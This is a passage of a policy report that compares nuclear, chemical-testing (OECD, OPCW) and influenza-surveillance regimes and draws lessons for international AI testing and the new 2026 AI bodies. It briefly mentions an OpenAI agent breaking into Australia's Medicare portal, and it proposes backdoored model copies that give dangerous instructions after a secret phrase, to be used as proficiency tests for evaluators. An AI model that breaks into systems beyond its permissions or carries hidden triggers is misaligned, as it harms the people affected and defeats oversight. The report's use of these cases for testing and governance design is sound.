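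The political comparison is even less favourable. Non-nuclear states accepted inspections in return for access to civil nuclear technology, and Belfield wants access to chips to serve the same purpose. That offer could attract a country that imports its chips, but it would be worth much less to the United States, whose companies design many of them. Inspection would matter most in the United States and China, which are both among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts from compulsory safeguards. An AI agency that copied this exemption would leave the leading developers uninspected.

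Belfield replies that the nuclear system also took decades to build and that countries can add one step at a time. He is right about the history. The IAEA was 40 years old when its Board approved the Additional Protocol, a reform that took six years after the discoveries in Iraq. But the nuclear material that inspectors count has changed little since 1957, while an AI agency might have to rewrite its thresholds every year.

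Even a perfect chip inspection system would cover only some of the dangers. OpenAI is a known company that trains its models in known places, so counting its chips in June 2026 would not have revealed that one of its agents was breaking into Australia's Medicare portal. Chip inspections are better suited to detecting a large training run that a company or government wants to hide. States could start looking for hidden training runs without anyone's permission by sharing satellite images and electricity data on large computing sites. Each government would draw its own conclusions, as it does with the test-ban data.

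## How chemical test results are accepted across borders

Governments that regulate chemicals mostly rely on tests done by others, often in another country, whereas nuclear inspectors check the material themselves. Since 1981 the members of the OECD have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals, which spares companies from repeating the same tests for each regulator. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a treaty body in The Hague, sends samples to national laboratories whose skill it tests regularly, because it needs results that its members will believe even when they suspect one another of a poisoning.

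### The three parts of Mutual Acceptance of Data

The OECD system, Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), is a form of mutual recognition. OECD's *Cutting Costs in Chemicals Management* explains that if a laboratory in one member country follows the agreed methods and quality rules, the other members must accept its results. This rule covers non-clinical studies, meaning studies on animals, cells or materials rather than human patients. Three things make this acceptance possible.

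Shared test guidelines describe how to carry out each kind of test. The guideline for a 90-day feeding study in rats, for example, requires at least three dose groups and an untreated control group, with at least ten males and ten females in each group. A standard study therefore uses at least 80 rats, wherever the laboratory is.

Good laboratory practice (GLP) is a set of rules for running and recording studies. One named scientist is responsible for the whole study and approves a written plan before it starts. Staff record the raw data as they produce them, colleagues from outside the study team check the work, and the laboratory keeps the records so that an inspector can reconstruct the study years later. American regulators introduced such rules in the 1970s after discovering that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had falsified results. GLP makes fraud and carelessness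 easier to detect, but it does not show that the scientists chose the right test.

National inspectors check that laboratories follow GLP. Inspectors from other countries periodically evaluate each national programme, partly by watching an inspection, much as international auditors examine national aviation authorities. This peer review matters because a regulator usually does not visit the foreign laboratory and has to trust the inspectors who did.

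Countries outside the OECD can join if they meet the same conditions. The OECD's *Quantifying the costs and savings* lists six that had fully joined by 2019: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa.

### From an Indian laboratory to a Canadian regulator

Suppose a Canadian company wants to sell a new pesticide at home and hires a laboratory in India for the 90-day feeding study. The laboratory follows the OECD guideline, and the Indian GLP authority has inspected the laboratory and found it compliant. The company sends the full report, including the data on individual rats, to Canada's pesticide regulator. The regulator cannot require the company to repeat the study just because it was done in India.

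If the figures look suspicious, Canada can ask the Indian authority to inspect the laboratory. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) lists this right as one of the system's benefits, because governments don't need to send as many inspectors abroad.

Canada can then set a lower safe dose than the company proposed, ask for a different kind of study, or refuse to approve the pesticide. Governments often disagree at this stage. The EU does not allow the weedkiller atrazine, because it could exceed the EU's groundwater limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre, which applies to almost every pesticide regardless of toxicity. The United States allows atrazine and accepts up to 3 micrograms per litre in drinking water. Under MAD, governments give up the right to demand a duplicate test, but they still decide how much risk to accept.

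### What the system saves

The OECD puts the net savings from its chemical safety programme at about €309 million a year. Most of this comes from tests that companies do not have to repeat, which it estimates with a simple formula:

savings = *n* × *c* × *r* × (*m* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of new products a year, *c* is the cost of testing one, *r* is the share of tests that a second regulator would reject without MAD, and *m* is the number of regions where companies sell the product. For pesticides, the saving is 11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5, or about €207 million. Biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives, add €61 million, and new industrial chemicals add €45 million, part of which comes from replacing laboratory tests with computer estimates. Smaller items bring the total to €318 million. The OECD then subtracts €8.4 million for its own staff and the time and travel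 of national delegates. It also calculates that the programme spares almost 33,000 laboratory animals a year in the testing of new industrial chemicals alone.

The weakest number in the savings estimate is the share of tests that companies would have to repeat. OECD's *Annex A. Responses from the survey of governments and industry* shows that it comes from companies, which benefit from the system and had a reason to guess high. If regulators rejected 20% of pesticide tests instead of 35%, the savings on pesticides would fall to €118 million. The OECD considers its figures conservative, because a regulator is unlikely to accept so much data from unfamiliar methods. Its cost figure leaves out national inspectors and what laboratories spend on following GLP, but its savings estimate also leaves out medicines, although makers of new drugs use many of the same tests. Even if the true savings were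 half as large, they would be many times the costs that the OECD counts.

### Almost ten years for one test guideline

MAD works only for tests that have a guideline, and member countries adopt guidelines by consensus. *Setting off on the right path* (Pohl, Morel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual route to adoption. Scientists develop a method, and a government official known as a national coordinator proposes it to the OECD. Validation must then show that the method is reliable and relevant for its purpose. One laboratory must get consistent results when it repeats the test, and independent laboratories must be able to reproduce them. The guideline is then drafted, goes through rounds of comments, and needs approval from the coordinators of all member countries.

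ToxTracker, a test for chemicals that damage DNA, shows how long this can take. It uses stem cells with six genes that light up in response to different kinds of damage or stress, so it needs no live animals. The dates below for the Dutch proposal come from the validation report (OECD, 2023), those for the laboratory work from National Toxicology Program slides (2024), and those for the work plan and consultation from OECD's *Draft new Test Guideline on the ToxTracker gene reporter assay* (2025). *The ToxTracker assay* (Hendriks, 2026) gives the dates of the review and approval.

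| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | The Netherlands submits the proposal |
| 2017–2022 | Seven laboratories test 64 compounds |
| 2023 | An international panel reviews the validation report |
| April 2025 | The OECD adds the guideline to its work plan |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | The public comments on the draft |
| April 2026 | National coordinators approve the validation report |
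| By mid-July 2026 | The OECD publishes the guideline |

The whole process took about nine years and eight months. Validation took more than half of that, and roughly two more years passed between the expert review and the guideline's addition to the work plan. After that, the OECD finished the guideline within 15 months.

ToxTracker may have been unusually slow. OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* says that validation can take "a couple of years or more" and puts the laboratory costs at €200,000 to €500,000, excluding staff. That is 1–2% of what a company spends on testing one new pesticide, yet developers struggle to raise the money. Academics gain little from repeating an experiment many times, because journals prefer new results. Pohl and colleagues add that research grants often end before the last rounds of comments.

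The OECD and others have tried to speed up the validation and adoption of test methods. In 2023 the OECD called for public money for validation. It also began to revise its validation guidance, which was 20 years old when Harrill described the project in *International harmonization of test method validation* (2025). The new version should make it clearer when a method is ready for validation, but ESTIV does not expect it before 2027 (*Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, 2026). An EU research project built an online guide to the process for scientists. The OECD also adds new methods to existing guidelines, which avoids writing separate ones. It added two skin allergy tests this way in 2026 (Slankster-Schmierer, *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates*, 2026). These changes should remove some delays, but none of them shortens the laboratory work much, and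 the OECD still needs every member's agreement.

### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It sends suspicious samples collected by its inspectors to some of its designated laboratories, national laboratories that have proved they can find traces of chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of these laboratories in 24 countries, including China, Iran, Russia and the United States.

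To qualify, a laboratory needs accreditation under an international quality standard and must do well in the OPCW's proficiency tests. For each test, one national laboratory adds chemicals related to chemical weapons to samples such as soil or water, and another helps evaluate the participants' reports. Participants do not know what the samples contain and have 15 days to find the chemicals and send in the evidence.

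The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory supplied the samples, and a Spanish laboratory evaluated the results. OPCW (2026) gives the results of the 25 regular participants, who had to find seven added chemicals.

| Grade | Chemicals identified with enough evidence | Laboratories |
|---|---|---:|
| A | All seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | More found than missed | 3 |
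| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

The grades depend on evidence as well as correct answers. The Hungarian laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because it did not support any of them with enough data. Five of the eight laboratories with a B had weak data for the same chemical, so the organisers can see where many laboratories need to improve. Any laboratory that makes a mistake must report the cause and the remedy before it can enter the next test.

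A laboratory must take part in a test at least once a year, with some exceptions, and its last three results must be three As, or two As and a B. If it falls short, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw its designation, and either way stops sending it real samples. Four laboratories were suspended in March 2026. The OPCW's table of grades suggests that these were the laboratories in Poland, Japan and Romania and one of the two in India, since only these had results below the required standard. The Polish laboratory had two As followed by a C. Under the ordinary rule, a laboratory needs three more good results before a C no longer counts, which takes more than a year at two tests a year.

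Laboratories need a separate designation, with separate tests, for blood and urine samples, because the traces are harder to find. The OPCW has been slow to extend the system to new substances. It began exercises on biological toxins in 2016, and ten years later its test for the poison ricin was still a trial, according to OPCW (2026).

### The Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification.

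The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes how its team checked the three patients' identity documents before taking blood, and collected its own samples from contaminated places. The team kept a full chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each sample from collection to analysis. It also asked for split samples, which are portions of material that British officials had already collected. If the designated laboratories had found something different from the British analysis of the same material, the OPCW would have known that one of the analyses was wrong. Split samples cannot show whether somebody tampered with the material before dividing it, so the team also needed samples it had collected itself.

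Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. Wilson (2018) reports in *OPCW Executive Council meeting* that all four found the nerve agent. Wilson was Britain's representative, but the OPCW's summary confirmed the British identification. The summary appeared 20 days after the team finished its fieldwork and did not publicly name the poison. The analysis could not show who had made the poison, and Britain's case against Russia relied on intelligence and other evidence. Designated laboratories later found the same chemical in samples from two people poisoned in nearby Amesbury that summer, one of whom died.

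The OPCW also included a control sample, to which its own laboratory had added a known chemical. A laboratory that misses the chemical in a control may also miss a poison in a real sample. Laboratories also use blanks, which contain none of the target chemicals, so a positive result suggests contamination or a mistake.

The control in the Salisbury case contained a precursor of BZ, a drug that causes confusion and hallucinations. Two laboratories correctly reported the precursor. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that a laboratory had found BZ, and said that NATO countries had possessed the drug while Russia had never developed it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü replied that the precursor came only from the control and had nothing to do with the samples from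 Salisbury. Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent* reported that Russian officials rejected this explanation.

The control worked as intended, but Russia could use a fragment of the results to cast doubt on the rest. The OPCW had given all members its full report but withheld the individual laboratories' reports, because these might reveal which laboratories had done the work. This secrecy protects the scientists from political pressure, but it also meant that other governments had to take the Director-General's word about the control. A sealed description of each control, written before the analysis and opened afterwards, would have let them check what he said.

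### What AI testers could copy

Good laboratory practice would be the easiest part to adapt. An institute could write its plan before a test, record the exact model and settings, keep every transcript and have someone outside the team check the work. The institutes in the Network's pilot traced their faulty settings through records like these. Such rules also last longer than the tests. The OECD has not revised the GLP principles since 1997, although it changes its test guidelines almost every year. AI institutes could agree now on how to keep records, even if their test questions soon go out of date. The Network's guidance of July 2026 already covers some of this, but no inspector checks whether its members follow it.

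AI testing institutes could also take proficiency tests. An organiser could train several copies of an open-weight model to misbehave in known ways, such as giving dangerous instructions after a secret phrase, and leave other copies unchanged as blanks. Institutes would examine the copies without knowing which was which. As in the OPCW's tests, a correct answer without evidence would earn no credit. An institute that failed could lose its accreditation until it improved.

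However, the organiser would know only about the faults it had added. A chemist can start with clean water, but nobody has a frontier model known to contain no dangerous behaviour. If an institute reported another fault, the organiser might not be able to tell whether it was real or a false alarm. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so a good grade would show only a minimum level of skill.

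Splitting a sample is easier with AI than with chemicals if testers can have the weights. Two institutes can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. But companies usually keep the weights of their best models on their own computers and let testers send questions. Testers then cannot easily confirm which version they are testing, or whether the company changed a safeguard between two institutes' tests, so a reliable chain of custody would have to begin inside the company.

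Duplicate tests help only if the testers make different mistakes. If two institutes each overlook a certain danger one time in ten and their errors are independent, both will overlook it only one time in 100. But if the errors come from software they share, both will overlook it one time in ten, and the second test adds nothing. Several national institutes use Britain's Inspect software, so at least one institute in each pair should use other tools.

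The OECD's test guidelines are much harder to copy for AI. Thiodiglycol, one of the seven chemicals in the OPCW's latest test, is the same molecule in every laboratory and will be the same in 20 years, whereas a developer can give a model new tools or remove a safeguard within days, and the old results may no longer apply. Guidelines also take too long to develop. When the Netherlands proposed ToxTracker in 2016, researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design on which today's frontier models are based. Even the final 15 months of the ToxTracker process would be too slow, because the complexity of tasks that AI can handle would double two to four times in that time at the pace reported by the UN's scientific panel.

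Published tests also lose their value faster in AI than in chemistry. Publishing a test does not change how a chemical behaves, but a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident, and the score is then a poor measure of what the model can do. The OPCW is a better example here because it publishes its procedures and grades but reveals the contents of the samples only afterwards. If AI tests worked this way, a foreign government would have to accept a result without seeing all the questions, or promise to keep them secret, whereas under MAD the Canadian regulator can review everything the Indian laboratory did.

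Companies would also need a reason to take part. Chemical companies support MAD because regulators require expensive tests before a product goes on sale. Few governments require an outside test before an AI model is released, so mutual recognition would save developers very little now. If the governments of several large markets required one, developers would have good reason to want a single test that all of those governments accept, and each government could still make its own decision about the model.

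## Influenza surveillance and the dispute over sharing samples

Influenza viruses mutate constantly, unlike the substances that chemical laboratories look for, which stay the same for decades. Last year's vaccine may therefore no longer match this year's virus. Governments track the changes through the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of national laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The network depends on countries sending in virus samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped doing so because it saw too little benefit in return.

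### From a patient to a vaccine

Suppose a doctor in Peru takes a nasal swab from a feverish patient. The national influenza centre tests the sample for influenza and, if it is positive, for the subtype, such as H3N2. The centre then decides whether to send the sample abroad. *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres*, from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, tells centres to choose from samples collected in the last four to eight weeks. Priority goes to viruses of unknown subtype and those from clinically significant cases or unusual outbreaks.

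The sample goes to a WHO collaborating centre, a laboratory equipped for detailed analysis. Scientists there sequence the virus's genes and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strain still block it. They infect ferrets with the vaccine strain, take blood serum once the animals have developed antibodies, and mix increasingly diluted serum with the new virus. If the serum blocks the vaccine strain at a dilution of 1 in 1,280 but the new virus only at 1 in 160, it is eight times less effective against the new virus. Scientists commonly treat a gap of that size as a warning that the vaccine is out of date.

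Experts from the network meet twice a year to recommend vaccine strains, in February for the next northern winter and in September for the next southern one. National regulators and manufacturers use the recommendations to license and produce vaccines. Production takes at least six months. The experts also review animal viruses that might start a pandemic (WHO, 2026).

### The laboratories and who pays for them

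WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) lists seven collaborating centres, in Australia, Britain, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Four regulatory laboratories help turn the chosen strains into licensed vaccines. WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISRS) in numbers* gives an older count of 144 national centres in 114 countries, alongside figures for 2017, when the network tested 3.5 million specimens.

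Only a small fraction of these specimens reach a collaborating centre. WHO says countries share about 20,000 virus samples a year. That looks low for recent years, because the Melbourne centre alone received 12,180 in 2024, according to *Report on influenza viruses received and tested* (2026).

Governments mostly pay for their own laboratories, though WHO helps poorer countries pay to ship samples. The collaborating centres have high costs because they keep secure facilities for dangerous viruses and carry out animal studies, but WHO's designation raises their standing at home and helps them win national funding. This arrangement lets China, Russia and the United States take part without paying for one another's laboratories, but the network is weakened if a large country cuts funding for its own.

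### A winter with the wrong strain

The Northern Hemisphere's flu vaccine for the winter of 2025–26 did not match subclade K, a new branch of H3N2. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, identified subclade K in August, according to its *Circulation of Drifted Influenza A(H3N2) Viruses Compared and Clinical Implications* (2025). CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, says in *WHO updates all 3 viral strains* that researchers first reported it in October.

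| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | WHO recommends strains for the northern winter |
| August 2025 | CDC identifies subclade K |
| September 2025 | Data at WHO's next meeting suggest that antibodies against the northern vaccine strains react weakly to it |
| October 2025 | Researchers report the new variant, after clinics have received their vaccines |
| Early December 2025 | Influenza peaks in Beijing |
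| 27 February 2026 | WHO recommends a strain that matches subclade K |
| Autumn 2026 | The updated vaccine becomes available in the north |

More than a year passed between the discovery of subclade K and the first matching vaccine. The 2026 Southern Hemisphere vaccine did not match it either, although CDC had identified the variant shortly before WHO chose the strains for that vaccine.

Doctors can measure the effect of a mismatch within the same season. They test patients with similar symptoms for influenza and compare the odds of vaccination in the two groups:

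effectiveness = 1 − (odds of vaccination among patients with influenza) / (odds among patients without it)

Suppose 60 of 200 patients with influenza are vaccinated, as are 80 of 200 patients without influenza. The odds of vaccination are 60/140 (0.43) in the first group and 80/120 (0.67) in the second, so the vaccine's effectiveness is 1 − 0.43/0.67, or about 36%.

The mismatched vaccine did better than many scientists had feared. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* reports effectiveness of 25–45% across all ages in 19 European countries, similar to other seasons. In the United States, Maloney, Reeves and colleagues found effectiveness of 22–34% against outpatient visits in adults and 38–41% in children (*Interim estimates of 2025-26 seasonal influenza vaccine effectiveness*). *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza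 A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* reports 23.5%, with a margin of error from 11.7% to 33.7%.

Tests on laboratory ferrets may have made the mismatch look worse than it was, because the ferrets have usually been exposed to only one influenza virus, whereas most people have been exposed to several related ones. *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* reports that vaccinated people's antibodies were only 1.62 times weaker against subclade K than against the vaccine strain.

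Even a moderate loss of protection matters when so many people fall ill. The same study estimates that influenza killed between 22,000 and 74,000 people in the United States that season, but it does not estimate how many a matched vaccine would have saved. Suppose 100,000 of every million vaccinated people would have caught influenza without the vaccine. At 35% effectiveness, 65,000 would still fall ill. If a better match raised effectiveness to 50%, 50,000 would fall ill, so the delay would cause 15,000 more illnesses per million vaccinated people.

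Faster production would lessen this problem. CIDRAP reports that mRNA vaccines might take six to eight weeks to make instead of six months. A company that started at the end of August 2025 could in principle have had a matched vaccine by late October, well before the December peak. Regulators would also have had to move quickly. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to consider an mRNA influenza vaccine from Moderna, then reversed its decision a week later.

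### Indonesia's refusal

In early 2007 the government of Indonesia, where more people had died of H5N1 bird flu than in any other country, stopped sending samples of the virus to WHO's laboratories. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that poor countries gave their viruses away, while companies in rich countries used them to make vaccines that the poor countries could not afford. An Australian company had already developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without the government's permission.

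Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses from its territory, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises states' rights over their genetic resources. Indonesia wanted a say in how others used its samples and a guarantee of affordable vaccines.

WHO and American officials replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Without recent viruses, laboratories could not tell whether H5N1 was adapting to humans or whether existing tests and experimental vaccines still worked. Some officials also argued that the International Health Regulations, binding rules on outbreaks that took effect in June 2007, required countries to share samples. This argument was weaker because the regulations require governments to report public health information but do not expressly require them to share virus samples.

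The officials were right about the danger, but their reply did not assure Indonesia that it would get a vaccine. The 2009 swine flu pandemic supported Indonesia's complaint, because rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance and donated doses reached many poorer countries late. Governments spent four years negotiating new rules, and during that time Indonesia sent samples only occasionally.

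### What the 2011 framework trades

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on 24 May 2011. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* (2024) describes two equally important aims: to have countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and to give them fair access to the resulting products. The framework does not apply to seasonal viruses.

The first benefit is a supply contract. A company that receives such a virus from the network agrees to provide benefits that suit its business. For vaccine and antiviral makers, the contract sets the percentage of production that WHO will receive during the next influenza pandemic. The contract is legally binding, whereas a promise to help after a pandemic has begun might not be.

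The second benefit is money from manufacturers of vaccines, drugs and tests, whose annual contribution the framework sets at half the network's running costs. WHO estimated those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, which gives a contribution of $28 million. The total was still $28 million in 2024, although American consumer prices had risen by more than 40% since 2010. Each year WHO sends companies a questionnaire to identify who should pay. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, their individual shares depend on their "nature and capacities".

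Most of the money helps countries with weak laboratories and health systems, and WHO reserves some for the next pandemic. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that companies have paid $350 million in total and that the framework has supported 86 countries. South Sudan, for example, now sends laboratory data to the network's shared database and has drafted its first pandemic plan, according to WHO. Such countries benefit even if no pandemic comes, and the improved surveillance also helps other countries.

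WHO has signed more than 100 supply contracts, which cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. If factories made four billion doses in the first year, WHO would get about 440 million. That would be a great improvement on 2009, but far less than low- and lower-middle-income countries would need, because nearly half of the world's people live there.

Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind. It has succeeded in raising money and securing contracts, but no influenza pandemic has yet tested whether companies will deliver. A government might also forbid a factory on its territory to export vaccines until its own population is supplied, whatever the contract with WHO requires.

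Technology has also weakened the supply contracts, which apply to companies that receive biological material. A company can now design some vaccines from a published genetic sequence without receiving the virus, so a country could share its information quickly and lose its claim to anything in return.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments tried to extend this kind of exchange to other diseases. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, for later. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

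The agreement aims to give WHO 20% of participating manufacturers' production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it donated. The annex must settle who owes this and when. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that richer countries wanted scientists and companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Without a record of who used a sequence, WHO would struggle to enforce any claim to products made with it. Supporters of open databases worry that registration and contracts would slow research.

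Negotiators had also not decided which pathogens the system would cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a draft that left open whether to exclude influenza viruses. Excluding them would spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of obligations, but it would leave influenza under the older framework, which secures a smaller share of production and has a gap in its coverage of genetic sequences.

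The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports significant progress on both access and benefits, with three more rounds planned between January and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. Even if governments meet that target, they will have spent two years on the annex, and ratification will then take more time.

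### After the American withdrawal

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026. It had contributed more than $680 million a year in recent years, according to US government figures cited by CIDRAP. It had already withdrawn from the Pandemic Agreement talks in 2025, so the agreement will not bind the country where several large vaccine companies are based. WHO's contracts with those companies may therefore matter more than the agreement.

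The influenza network has so far kept American cooperation. CDC scientists planned to join the February strain meeting online, and two of the recommended viruses came from Missouri and Pennsylvania. In April, WHO still counted the United States among the countries with collaborating centres. S K and Mahatole report in *Les experts consultatifs de la FDA américaine recommandent les souches* that the FDA's advisers voted unanimously on 1 October to recommend strains for the 2027 southern season, six days after WHO published its recommendations.

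This cooperation continues because CDC gets viruses from around the world and other laboratories get its specialised tests. But nothing obliges an American government to continue, and other laboratories would struggle to replace its support quickly. Countries with CDC influenza funding have supplied about 71% of the specimens considered at WHO's strain meetings. Even before the withdrawal, in 2019, only eight of the world's 17 influenza transmission zones sent enough specimens in time for the collaborating centres to reliably identify new variants. New centres in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong should spread the work more widely, although WHO expects them to concentrate at first on training and support for poorer countries.

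### What AI testers and developers could exchange

An AI developer that reports an incident today risks bad publicity and perhaps a fine, and may get nothing in return. A shared reporting system could give it prompt warnings about similar failures at other companies, and some legal protection for near misses it reports quickly. Governments could offer skilled testing in exchange for access to unreleased models. They would need to put these benefits in writing, because Indonesia learned that a general appeal to shared safety does not guarantee much.

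Countries that only use AI have less to bargain with than Indonesia had. Indonesia held viruses that no other country could supply. In the Medicare break-in, OpenAI held most of the evidence, and Australia mainly had its own server logs. Countries in Australia's position could pool their logs and incident reports and share them only with developers that contribute their own reports.

The influenza framework's payment formula would be easier to adapt. If a joint body had the same budget as the British institute, reportedly £66 million a year, and developers paid half, they would together pay £33 million. A company that disliked the results could still withdraw its models, so payment and access would need separate commitments.

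A twice-yearly update, like the one for influenza vaccines, would probably be too slow for AI tests. About nine months passed between WHO's choice of strains in February 2025 and the December peak. At the pace reported by the UN scientific panel, the complexity of tasks that AI can handle would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8 in that time. Unlike vaccines, AI tests need no factory, and an institute can send a new one to its partners the same day. Testers could keep a regular meeting for settled standards and issue new tests whenever an incident reveals a gap.

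Influenza scientists also measure each season how much protection an outdated vaccine still gives. AI institutes could similarly check, after every serious incident, whether their existing tests would have predicted it. They would then know which tests to replace first, but they would need enough technical detail from the developer to recreate the incident.

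## New global bodies proposed in 2026

No international body for AI testing includes both China and the United States, although laboratories in the two countries still exchange influenza viruses. Governments launched three initiatives in 2026 that could lead to new global institutions. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, signed none of them.

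### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, but no country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists all 29 signatories. Ten are African and 12 are Asian, including China. The others are Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela. No EU or G7 country signed, and Kenya is the only signatory that also belongs to the Network.

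Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its general aim is to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists three main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonising technical standards, making countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. The Russian business site Klerk (2026) adds joint research, education, and the use of AI in industry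 and medicine.

None of these accounts mentions model testing, incident reporting or inspections. WAICO could still take up testing later, because harmonised standards might cover test methods. For now it mainly offers poorer countries access to technology and training, which many of them may need more urgently than a laboratory for testing frontier models. The official summaries give no budget or formula for contributions. As host, China will probably pay much of the early cost, which would give it considerable influence over what the staff work on.

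It is also unclear when WAICO will legally exist. Signing a treaty usually shows only that a government intends to join. The government is bound once it ratifies or accepts the treaty, and the treaty takes effect when enough governments have done so. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to set up the organisation (Yicai, 2026). Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had since accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined.

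Klerk reports that the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but later gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it. The second is much more plausible, because a Russian decree cannot bring a treaty into force for 38 countries. The date is therefore weak evidence that WAICO has begun to operate.

WAICO has an advantage over the Network because it includes a government with legal authority over leading Chinese developers. China could arrange for testers from other member countries to examine an unreleased Chinese model, but WAICO's published functions do not require it to.

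### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September 2026. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories that day: one from the European Commission, two from Finland (its president and prime minister), and one from each of 19 other countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, either because another country had joined or because she counted Finland twice.

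The signatories extend beyond the West and include the leaders of Kenya, Singapore and South Africa and ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had also signed the WAICO agreement two months earlier, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two. Half of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed two days after his country's AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare break-in.

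The leaders made a separate request to each of three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
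- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request is oddly addressed to companies, which can promise to have their models tested but cannot make testing mandatory. Only governments can do that, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring the tests.

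The third request goes further than anything the Network has attempted, but it is the vaguest. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. A useful threshold would need an agreed test, an agreed score and someone with the access to run the test. In the Network's pilot, three institutes tested a model that anyone could download on school mathematics and initially got different scores. If a score triggered an emergency meeting of governments, a developer or its home state would have a strong reason to dispute the test settings.

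### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration differs from the Call mainly because companies signed it too. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the following signatories on 9 November:

- nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom;
- nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

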